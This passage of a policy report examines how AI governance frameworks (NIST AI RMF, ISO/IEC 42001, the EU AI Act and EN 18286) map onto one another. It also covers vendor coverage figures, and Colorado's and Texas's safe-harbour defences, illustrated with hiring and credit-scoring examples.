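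Scarfone and colleagues warn users not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, which is the chaining problem again. They wrote their method for cybersecurity and privacy, though they think it should work for any subject. Microsoft's AI crosswalk does not use it.

More careful labels do not always give much more information. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, has applied the set-theory labels to ISO/IEC 42001. For the clause on leadership, it labels nearly every link "intersects with" and one "subset of". Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-theory style mainly for documents with few intersecting links, because that label does not show what the overlap is. For two documents as different as a management standard and a risk framework, someone will often have to read both, and it is better to say so than to publish a table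 with no blanks that implies otherwise.

### Coverage figures from vendors

Software vendors count links like these and sell the result as "coverage". TheArtOfService advertises three figures for ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act on one page:

- 100%, because all 38 ISO controls have at least one possible link to the Act (38/38).
- 39.5%, because work done for the ISO standard provides evidence for 17 of the 43 requirements into which the vendor divides the Act (17/43).
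- 57.9%, because work done for the Act provides evidence for 22 of the 38 ISO controls (22/38).

The vendor explains why the figures differ. The first counts ISO controls with any candidate link, before review, so one weak link per control is enough for a perfect score. The second counts AI Act requirements, which is the count a firm worried about the Act would want. But a hurried buyer will see "0 gaps" at the top of the page well before the 26 gaps further down. The page also reports that 45 ISO controls have no equivalent in the Act, although the standard has only 38 controls.

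The lower figure is not an established finding either, because an AI tool, Claude Code, judged the links. A second pass, meant to challenge those judgments, examined 88 candidates and removed none. All 88 may have been sound, but a review that rejects nothing is weak evidence of that. The vendor offers to have a human practitioner review the pair on request.

All such percentages depend on how someone divides the law into requirements. The Act has 113 articles, and a vendor that divided it into 20 requirements would get a different percentage from one that divided it into 200. Each requirement also counts equally, however long it takes to meet. In the vendor's sample, one of the gaps is human oversight of high-risk systems, which might take our firm several months of redesign to close, while another gap might take an afternoon. The customer would learn more from the list of 26 gaps than from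 any of the percentages.

### Three differences that remain

Dhiman calls the common crosswalks "incomplete and, in places, misleading" and argues that three differences between the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act would remain even with a perfect mapping.

The first is legal status, since only the Act is binding. NIST describes its Playbook, a companion to the framework, as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety", and firms may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. It is therefore unclear what complying with the NIST half of Microsoft's crosswalk would mean.

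The second difference is what each framework governs. The NIST AI RMF governs the work of managing risk over a system's life, rather than the organisation or a particular system. One organisational control may therefore need a separate record for each system. For example, a firm with one bias-testing policy and three credit-scoring systems needs three sets of test results.

The frameworks also define risk differently. The EU AI Act classifies risk by a list of uses, while the NIST framework relies on measurement, so the two can give different results for the same credit-scoring system. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as something the organisation should keep reducing. A table of matching headings can't settle which of these views the firm should act on.

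The argument is persuasive, and the rows in Microsoft's crosswalk support it, especially on the second point. Dhiman's own remedy is less certain, and Dhiman admits that it is still untested in the field. It sorts the firm's duties into eight domains, such as data quality and human oversight, and links each control to its sources and to the evidence for it. Dhiman sensibly proposes testing it on a set of real systems and comparing the duplicated work and the number of gaps found with those of a firm that runs each framework separately.

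### The case for crosswalks

Crosswalks still have some use. A firm that runs separate programmes for certification, internal risk management and legal compliance will often keep three inventories and three risk registers, usually in different departments. According to Dhiman, this produces duplicated controls, unclear responsibility and avoidable cost. With a crosswalk, the legal department can at least see when the engineers already have a document it would otherwise commission.

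Reusing evidence saves the most work when several readers need the same item, such as the results of a bias test, and a good mapping shows where it belongs in each file. Dhiman's medical example is a system that decides which scans a radiologist should read first. One risk exercise for that system could serve as the risk file for the Act, the mapping and measuring work for NIST, and the impact assessment for ISO.

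Mappings can also improve the frameworks. Scarfone and colleagues note that comparing two documents line by line exposes ambiguous wording and duplicated items, which the publishers can fix in the next version. If experts write mappings in a common format, software can read them. NIST's National Online Informative References Program collects such mappings in one place so that people can compare them.

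It is unclear how much money the crosswalk saves firms, because Dhiman's proposed comparison has not yet been done. The savings probably depend on how a firm uses the crosswalk. Someone who uses it as an index will find a relevant document faster and then read it. The danger is that a purchasing department may accept the filled-in table without reading the documents.

### What certificates change in practice

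If crosswalks encourage more firms to seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the effect on safety depends on what those firms do differently. Even the number of certificates is hard to establish. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals from ISO's annual survey for 16 standards, but ISO/IEC 42001, then about a year old, is not one of them. The一survey counted 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 (quality management), 676,232 for ISO 14001 (environmental management), and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security).

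Only announcements by individual companies remain. AWS described itself as the first major cloud provider with an accredited certificate, and in November 2025 it passed its first yearly follow-up audit with no findings. KPMG Canada (2026) announced its own certificate and said that the process had given it "practical experience and insights we can share with clients". Both firms have a commercial interest in reassuring customers who worry about AI. That is no reason to doubt their certificates, but neither firm's announcement mentions a test it added or a product it changed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an audit without findings reflects an excellent management system or a lenient auditor.

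Research on the older standards is more informative. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Certification was therefore associated with clear differences in business performance but much weaker ones in safety, which ISO 9001 does not directly address.

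The evidence on ISO 14001 is somewhat more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining the standard improved compliance with government regulations. They suggest that the standard's good reputation gave firms a reason to take costly steps they would not have taken alone.

These results are evidence that management certificates can be more than paperwork, but the findings may not apply to AI. Potoski and Prakash could check the certificate against an independent record of the facilities' compliance with public rules, and most AI systems have no comparable record. To find out whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes credit scores fairer, a researcher would need error rates for different groups of borrowers, before and after certification, from firms with and without the certificate. Firms rarely publish such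 figures. Until they do, or a regulator collects them, the safest assumption is that a certificate improves record-keeping and may improve testing where someone at the firm already wanted to test.

### NIST's revision of the framework

A crosswalk also has the gaps of the frameworks it maps, so a firm that relied on a mapping from the NIST AI RMF would have no row for a risk that the framework omits. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) audited the NIST framework and two European tools for security weaknesses, and concluded that the NIST framework did not address about 69% of the risks identified. Madhavan and colleagues devised the scoring method themselves, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

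The framework may also lose some material soon. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now notes at the top of its page. NIST says the revision is in progress, but had not released it by early December 2026. It plans to update the Playbook afterwards. Meanwhile, it is adding to the framework. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile that will point operators towards specific practices.

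According to Dickey's *AI by any other name*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", although existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST's AI topic page (2017) is now titled *Super intelligence*, but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework by its original name.

None of the 72 subcategories mentions misinformation, so that deletion would mainly affect the explanatory text. The other two deletions could change rows of the crosswalk, because Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2 recommend demographically diverse teams and Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and running models. NIST has not yet said what it will do with these subcategories, or whether it will also change the row on fairness and bias, which does not use the word "diversity". If it deletes Measure 2.12, the American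 bank will have one fewer question to ask its supplier, but the ISO auditor can still ask how the firm assesses its systems' effects on society.

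## Voluntary frameworks as a legal defence in Colorado and Texas

The NIST AI RMF is voluntary, but a state legislature can reward firms for following it. Colorado did this in 2024 and Texas in 2025. The legislature creates a duty or a ban, then adds a safe harbour for firms that follow a named framework.

Basing a legal defence on a voluntary framework saves legislators from writing technical rules that they would have to amend every few years. It also makes a state's law depend on a document that people outside the legislature can rewrite.

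### The defence in Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that make or heavily influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age or another protected trait, so a firm could breach the duty without meaning to discriminate.

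Reasonable care is roughly what a careful firm would have done in the same position, and a firm often learns whether it did enough only after someone sues. Colorado's law used risk frameworks to make this more predictable. According to BSA's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a copy of the act with the software trade group's proposed edits, deployers needed a risk management programme that was reasonable for their size and systems in light of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. They also had to assess each system's impact every year and, as HR Dive reported, within 90 days of a modification. An assessment written for another law counted if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. If a deployer did everything the act required, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

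The affirmative defence was for a firm that had already violated the act. According to the text on FindLaw, the firm had to prove three things:

- It found the violation through feedback it had encouraged, an internal review, or adversarial testing or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail).
- It cured the violation.
- It otherwise complied with the latest NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or with one that the attorney general had designated.

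Following a framework was never enough by itself to establish a defence. A firm that first learned of its violation from the attorney general probably had no defence, however good its management system was.

Read literally, the third condition of the defence required compliance with both NIST and ISO guidance, although the act accepted either for the risk programme. This may have been careless drafting. It is also unclear, as with Microsoft's crosswalk, what complying with the NIST guidance would have meant.

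The defence worked only against the attorney general, who alone could enforce the act. A rejected job applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and the employer could not use the defence in that case.

### Why Colorado replaced the law

No firm used the defence, because Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. The legislature had already moved the start date from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Governor Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It applies from 1 January 2027, although *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

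The main complaint was the cost to business. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, from a law firm, describes years of negotiation between supporters of more consumer protection and people worried about the burden on business, and reports that many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid Colorado. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws and that the EU had just agreed to delay its own. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both Colorado laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

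None of these complaints was about the defence itself, which seems to have disappeared because the legislature removed the duty it applied to. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new law contains no affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
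| Deployer's risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required | Dropped |
| What the developer tells the deployer | Uses, data, limits, and how it tested for discrimination | Uses, data and limits |
| Notice to the person | Before the decision, with reasons after a refusal | Before the decision, with an explanation within 30 days of a refusal |
| Defence based on NIST and ISO | Yes | No |
| Curing a violation | Part of the defence | 60 days after the attorney general's notice |

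The legislature dropped the duties most likely to reveal bias in a system before anyone used it. Most of the remaining provisions help people who have already been refused. They can ask the deployer to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

The new cure period partly replaces the old defence but requires less of firms. Under the 2024 law, a firm had to find its own violation. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the attorney general has to find it and, if a cure seems possible, give the firm 60 days to fix it. Firms that violate the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this chance, and the cure provisions expire in 2030. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first budget year and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post, so the department may not do much searching for violations.

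### The narrower ban in Texas

Texas has a ban and a defence, but the ban is much narrower than Colorado's old duty. HB 149, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class. Disparate impact, where a practice has worse results for one group, is not enough by itself to prove intent.

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* protects a defendant that discovers a violation through feedback, through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. Only the internal review route requires the defendant to substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

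The Profile is NIST's 2024 companion to the AI RMF for systems that generate content such as text and images. Dhiman counts twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions in it. An employer whose hiring tool only produces a score would more naturally rely on the AI RMF itself or on ISO/IEC 42001, which should both qualify as recognised frameworks.

The defence does not mention curing the violation, so on a literal reading a firm could find one, leave it in place and still escape liability. A judge would probably resist that reading. It is also unclear how a firm would discover its own intent by testing. The most likely case is that a rogue manager set a hiring tool to reject women and the employer noticed when it compared acceptance rates. The act also presumes that defendants used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", but the chapter contains no such requirement. The phrase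 may be left over from an earlier, stricter draft.

Texas also gives every firm 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general may sue. A firm that cures the violation in that time, documents the cure and changes its policies pays no penalty, whether or not it follows a framework. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, with daily penalties if the violation continues.

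### An employer with good paperwork

Suppose an employer in Denver and Dallas uses a tool that scores CVs. A thousand men and a thousand women apply, and the tool selects 300 of the men and 180 of the women for interview. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% that US employment regulators have long used as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. Nobody intended this difference. The tool learned from past hires to mark down gaps in employment, which more of the women have. The employer has a policy, a list of its AI systems, named people in charge, and an impact assessment that recommends monitoring for gender bias, but nobody has compared the two selection rates.

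Under Colorado's 2024 law, the paperwork would not have excused the employer, because it had neither discovered nor cured anything. If it had compared the rates, changed the tool, tested it again and complied with the frameworks, it would have had a good defence against the attorney general. Women who missed out could still have sued under discrimination law. If women had been interviewed at the same rate as men, another 120 would have had an interview.

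Under Colorado's 2026 law, a hiring tool's bias against women is not in itself a violation. The employer must tell applicants about the tool, explain rejections and offer a human review. Women who sue can rely on existing discrimination law, and the court must divide fault between the employer and the tool's developer. Neither company can use a contract to shift its share of the liability to the other. The employer can show the court its NIST documentation, but no provision makes that documentation a defence.

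In Texas, the employer needs no defence under HB 149 because it did not intend to discriminate. It would need one if a manager had deliberately set the tool to mark women down. The employer would escape liability if its own testing revealed the manager's action, but if an internal review revealed it, the employer would also have to show substantial compliance with a framework. The defence protects it only against the state's action under HB 149. The women could still sue under federal employment law, which allows claims based on disparate impact.

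So neither state's defence would have spared the employer from compensating the applicants. At most, it could have avoided a state penalty.

### Whether a safe harbour leads to more safety work

Supporters of safe harbours argue that a duty of reasonable care alone is too vague to guide anyone. A firm that cannot tell how much care is enough may do very little, or spend its money on lawyers. A named framework gives the firm definite steps to follow and a legal defence for following them. Supporters also argue that protecting firms that find and fix their own violations makes testing less risky. Without that protection, a firm's lawyers may prefer that nobody measures bias, because opponents could use the results in court.

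A legal defence is worth no more than the liability it removes. Suppose that following a framework properly costs an employer $100,000 a year, and that the employer has a 1% chance each year of losing a case that costs it $2 million. Its expected loss is $20,000 a year, so even a perfect defence would save it less than the work costs. The employer may still do the work to please its customers, but not because of the safe harbour. The defence is worth especially little in Texas, because the ban is narrow and firms can cure violations without penalty.

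Similar defences have existed for longer in cybersecurity law. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business an affirmative defence against tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. To use the defence, the business must have maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO/IEC 27000 standards. The Act does not require businesses to have such a programme. Utah adopted a similar defence in 2021, and Connecticut gave businesses a weaker version that protects them only from punitive damages.

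The idea is evidently popular with legislators, but whether it made anyone's data safer is much less clear. Ohio does not register the programmes, and no well-known study compares breaches or security spending there with those in similar states. Courts also seem to apply the defence rarely, perhaps because so many breach cases settle or are dismissed early.

Researchers know more about encryption. Many states excuse a firm from notifying customers of a breach if the lost data was encrypted, which is a safe harbour for a single security measure. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) found that encryption at American hospitals was associated with no decrease in publicised data losses, and with an increase in losses from internal fraud and missing equipment. Staff may have taken less care of a laptop they believed to be safe. Encryption could still have reduced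 the harm from these incidents, because a thief may have been unable to read the data.

This evidence only weakly supports the claim that safe harbours lead to more safety work, though it does not refute the claim. The hospital results suggest that what a legislature rewards matters. If it rewards adopting a measure or a framework, a firm can earn the reward without finding any problems. Colorado's 2024 defence was better designed in this respect, because the firm had to find a violation and fix it.

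### Whether courts can tell compliance from paperwork

Critics object that judges cannot distinguish a firm that substantially complies with a framework from one that has merely written the documents. HB 149 does not define substantial compliance, and the Profile's 200 or so actions are only suggestions. A judge may well be swayed by the amount of documentation.

Employment law offers good evidence for this worry. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal civil rights opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly treated the existence of structures that employers had adopted to show compliance, such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, as a sign that the employer had complied, without asking whether those structures worked.

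One reply is that courts regularly judge professional standards. In medical negligence cases, experts on both sides explain what a competent doctor would have done. The firm also has the burden of proof under a defence like Colorado's, so vague records should count against it. The state can also demand more than policies. The Texas attorney general can ask a firm for the metrics it uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations, and a description of how the firm monitors it after release. The employer in our example would have had to admit that it had no selection rates.

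The reply is stronger for some defences than for others. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when they had to rule on things they could not observe, and when the plaintiffs had little power. It is hard for a court to observe whether a firm has a sound risk culture, but much easier to check whether women's selection rate rose after a fix. Colorado's old defence would have given the court at least one checkable fact, since the firm had to prove the cure. Under the internal-review route in Texas, a court could hear mostly about the framework.

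### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress has so far failed to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were circulating similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks the order has complicated matters for businesses in Colorado, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

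In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more detailed proposal, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* specifies that these are laws "targeting the development of AI models", and that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In July, a narrower House bill took up the draft's ideas on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Congress had passed neither by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI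 Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard is possible.

The effect on the defences would depend on how the override was worded. An override limited to model development would probably leave most of Colorado's 2026 law in force, because that law concerns decisions about people. The Texas ban covers both developing and deploying a discriminatory system, so the override might remove only the part on development. A broader override of all state AI laws would remove the Texas ban along with its defence, and firms would then have one less reason to test their systems. General discrimination law would presumably still apply, but neither state ever offered the NIST framework as a defence to claims under that law.

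Texas may offer little resistance if federal law prohibits states from enforcing their AI laws. In a signing statement attached to the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), Governor Greg Abbott promised to protect the state's federal funding in that case.

The federal government can also change the Texas defence without a vote in Congress, because HB 149 refers to the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile. Each revision changes what a firm needs for the internal-review route. Ohio gives businesses a year to adapt when a cybersecurity framework changes, but HB 149 has no such period. If NIST deleted a test from the Profile, a Texas firm could stop running it and keep its defence.

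## EN 18286 and Europe's decision to write its own AI quality standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. European standards bodies can adopt or adapt an international standard, but for this duty they wrote a new one, EN 18286, after the European Commission had found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the law. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and it came out about eight months before the Act entered into force.

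### Two definitions of risk

The Commission presented its objections at a webinar on 30 May 2024. *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (Evas, 2024) contrasted two definitions of risk. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO's management standards define it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on the organisation's own objectives.

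The same credit score can pass under one definition and fail under the other. Suppose a bank uses the firm's score on 10,000 applicants a year, 500 of whom have seasonal income.

| | Salaried | Seasonal |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,500 | 500 |
| Would repay the loan | 9,000 | 400 |
| Would repay, but the bank refuses them | 450 (5%) | 120 (30%) |

The firm's objective is that wrong refusals should cost a client bank no more than €200,000 a year in lost profit. If the bank loses €300 on each good borrower it turns away, its 570 wrong refusals cost €171,000, so the score meets the objective.

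Under the Act's definition, the firm must consider the harm to applicants. Among applicants who would have repaid, seasonal workers are six times as likely to be refused as salaried workers, and a refusal can keep someone from buying a home. If many of the seasonal workers are migrants, the score may also discriminate by ethnic origin. The firm would struggle to justify accepting that risk, even if it costs the bank little.

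ISO/IEC 42001 also requires firms to assess how their systems affect individuals and groups, and a firm that made equal treatment one of its objectives would fall short of that objective in this case. But the firm chooses its objectives under the ISO standard, whereas the Act specifies that health, safety and fundamental rights must be protected.

ISO itself publishes both definitions of risk, one for safety and one for management. Evas notes that the Act's definition matches the one in ISO Guide 51, which ISO wrote for people who write safety standards. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard.

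### The other objections to ISO/IEC 42001

At the same webinar, Josep Soler Garrido of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, listed further problems with ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion guidance on risk, ISO/IEC 23894. He said they focus on the organisation and contain little about the product, offer more guidance than requirements, and do not cover all of the Act. The complaint about guidance applies more to ISO/IEC 23894, since ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that an auditor can check.

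ISO/IEC 42001 lets a firm select controls from a list and justify leaving others out. adamleonsmith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a harmonised standard may not leave such choices to the provider. Under the Commission's checklist, these standards should have wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce. If providers could pick their own controls, two firms could both claim the presumption of conformity after doing quite different work.

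The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from later in 2024, is more conciliatory. It notes that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, but it also finds some relevant clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 and suggests that a European standard could refer to them. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" over risk and the purpose of the management system.

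This is a good legal argument, because an authority can hardly presume that a firm has protected applicants when the firm may have managed only its own losses. But it is not evidence that firms using ISO/IEC 42001 build worse systems, because the Commission compared texts rather than the systems themselves.

### What EN 18286 requires

CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards bodies, develop the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. They opened the draft of EN 18286 to public comment from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, they adopted the final standard on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, nearly three and a half years after its first request for AI standards.

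CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), uses "quality" to mean compliance with the legal requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas quality in ISO 9001 includes what customers expect. Under the draft, a credit-scoring system that satisfies banks can therefore still be of poor quality if it doesn't meet those legal requirements.

Several of the draft's requirements would change what the credit-scoring firm does:

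- It has to write a test plan for each system, with numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting the results. The plan must also cover misuse that the firm can reasonably foresee.
- It has to complete validation before it sells the system, and check again after changes.
- It has to control what it buys from others, including training data.
- It has to monitor the system after sale, report serious incidents, and tell banks and authorities when a system turns out not to comply.

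The test plan matters most to the seasonal workers. If the firm wrote down that no large group of good borrowers should face more than an 8% chance of refusal, a result of 30% would fail, and the firm would have to act. But the firm also sets the limit, so a careless or unscrupulous one could choose 35%, or never test seasonal workers as a group. The standard requires the firm to commit to a limit and keep the evidence, which an authority can then challenge. The criteria for an appropriate limit belong in the standards on risk and accuracy, which are not ready.

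Some of the draft's most protective parts are optional. Providers "should" consider consulting the people their systems affect, and the advice on how to do so is in an annex that imposes no duties. Providers "can" set up a confidential channel for staff to report concerns.

### What Annex ZA covers

The presumption of conformity covers only part of what a standard discusses. Annex ZA of EN 18286 is a table that matches the standard's clauses to articles of the law. In the draft, the table covers Article 17(1), the first sentence of Article 11(1), and Article 72, on monitoring after sale.

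Article 17(1) lists thirteen elements of a quality management system, from a compliance strategy to the responsibilities of managers. For risk management, the draft's table adds the condition that the provider must use a system that complies with Article 9. EN 18286 does not set out such a system, so the provider must show in another way that it has one.

The first sentence of Article 11(1) requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. The annex leaves out the rest of that article, which covers what the documentation must show. The firm is therefore presumed to meet the duty to keep documentation, but not the requirements for its content.

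The draft's table also marks Article 17(2) as "Not covered". That paragraph lets providers adapt their quality system to their size, so a small firm can't rely on EN 18286 to show that it has scaled its procedures down correctly. The table doesn't include the requirements for data, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

The European Commission's amended request for the standards, which predates the 2026 changes to the Act, describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, but not Article 17. The Commission has now cited a standard that is mostly about Article 17, but a careful provider would still read the citing decision and the amended Article 40 before relying on it.

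If an authority asks in 2028 why the score causes seasonal workers to be wrongly refused, the firm will not be able to rely on EN 18286 and will have to produce its own evidence on data and accuracy.

### Summaries that go further than the text

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announces that "This standard changes everything" and describes a clearer route to conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17", but beyond Article 17 the draft's annex covers only Article 72 and one sentence of Article 11. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that the standard addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. The standard requires the provider to plan for all four but leaves how to carry them out to other standards.

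Even the well-informed post by adamleonsmith describes the draft as designed to cover Article 17 comprehensively, although the draft itself excludes Article 17(2).

iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from a seller of standards, errs in the other direction. It lists EN 18286 as unpublished and not harmonised, which stopped being true in October. It also describes the standard as covering the improvement of a quality system. The draft's scope did include improvement, but the abstract of the final version, in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, mentions only definition, implementation and maintenance. A firm that prepared from the draft should check its work against the final text.

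### Annex C and the ISO certificate

Many firms already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so the European committee added a table to EN 18286 that matches the clauses of the two standards. The table is Annex C in the final version and was Annex D in the draft. Meeting every matching ISO clause does not give a firm a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

Unlike Microsoft's crosswalk, the draft's table has blanks where a European clause has no ISO counterpart. The clause on a strategy for regulatory compliance has none, and neither does any part of clause 9, which covers deployment, suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and failures to comply. The blanks show a certified firm where most of its new work will be.

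The table is coarse, though. It pairs the European chapter on "product realization" with the ISO chapter on "operation", but the European chapter contains test plans with acceptance limits, which a firm won't produce by following the ISO chapter alone. The table also understates the overlap in clause 9. It shows no match for that clause, although according to a note in the draft, the paragraph on documenting failures is identical to one in ISO/IEC 42001.

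These notes are more useful than the table because they mark where the committee borrowed ISO wording and, often, what it changed. The paragraphs on leadership and policy, for instance, follow ISO/IEC 42001 but base the objectives on the law. The credit-scoring firm can probably keep its staff training and document control arrangements with minor edits. It would have to rewrite its objectives, and it may have no procedure for reporting serious incidents to a public authority.

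### The standards still to come

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and only quality management has a finished harmonised standard. The draft of EN 18286 lists the others, using "prEN" to mark European standards that are still drafts.

| Standard | Subject | Part of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10 |
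| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Supports Article 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Articles 12–14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Event logs | Supports Article 12 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Testing language systems | Supports Article 15 |
| prEN 18281 | Testing computer vision systems | Supports Article 15 |

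A standard on conformity assessment, for Article 43, is also being developed. According to the European Parliament's research service, all the remaining standards were still under development on 21 October 2026.

For the seasonal workers, the standards on bias, datasets and accuracy matter far more than EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC have finished EN 18286, which covers how a provider organises its work, before the standards that describe what a good result looks like.

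Two of the drafts in the table are joint texts with ISO. The JRC also thought that ISO's work on transparency could be a solid foundation, and that existing ISO security controls would cover part of what the Act requires. Europe is therefore rejecting only some of ISO's work. A risk assessment changes depending on whether it counts losses to the firm or to the public, while a log of what a system did is much the same for either purpose.

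### How late standards delayed the law

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. The JRC attributes the early delays to the difficulty of agreeing on what each standard should cover. In February 2025, about a dozen EU officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

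Duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Official Journal published it on 24 July 2026, nine days before the Annex III duties were due to start. The Omnibus gives the late standards as one reason for the delay, and it also set out to address slow progress in setting up national authorities.

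The case for waiting is that, without standards, firms would have had to guess what the law required, pay for advice, and perhaps redo the work once the standards appeared. Small firms would have found this hardest. But harmonised standards are voluntary, and the Act's requirements applied to providers with or without them. The draft of EN 18286 says that such requirements support conformity assessment "even in the absence of harmonized standards". The Commission could also have written its own substitutes, called common specifications, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to.

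The harm from postponement is easy to overlook because it falls on people who never hear about the standards. In the credit-scoring example, the bank wrongly refuses 120 seasonal workers a year, or 160 over the extra 16 months. Some of them would have been refused anyway, since a new legal duty doesn't fix a model immediately. Other rules, such as discrimination law, still apply, but none of them makes the provider test the score in the way the Act will.

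The new dates are not much easier to meet. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of public comment to its citation in the Official Journal. A standard that entered public comment on 5 December 2026 and took as long would be cited on 19 November 2027, less than two weeks before the duties begin for credit scoring. Firms could hardly redesign a product in that time, so some will have to work from drafts.

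### Whether Europe needed its own standard

Supporters of a separate standard can argue that it fits the law better, since the EU should grant the presumption of conformity only to firms that have met the law's requirements. A standard that lets a firm judge risk by its own objectives would give the provider in the example that presumption, even though good borrowers with seasonal incomes are refused loans because of its score.

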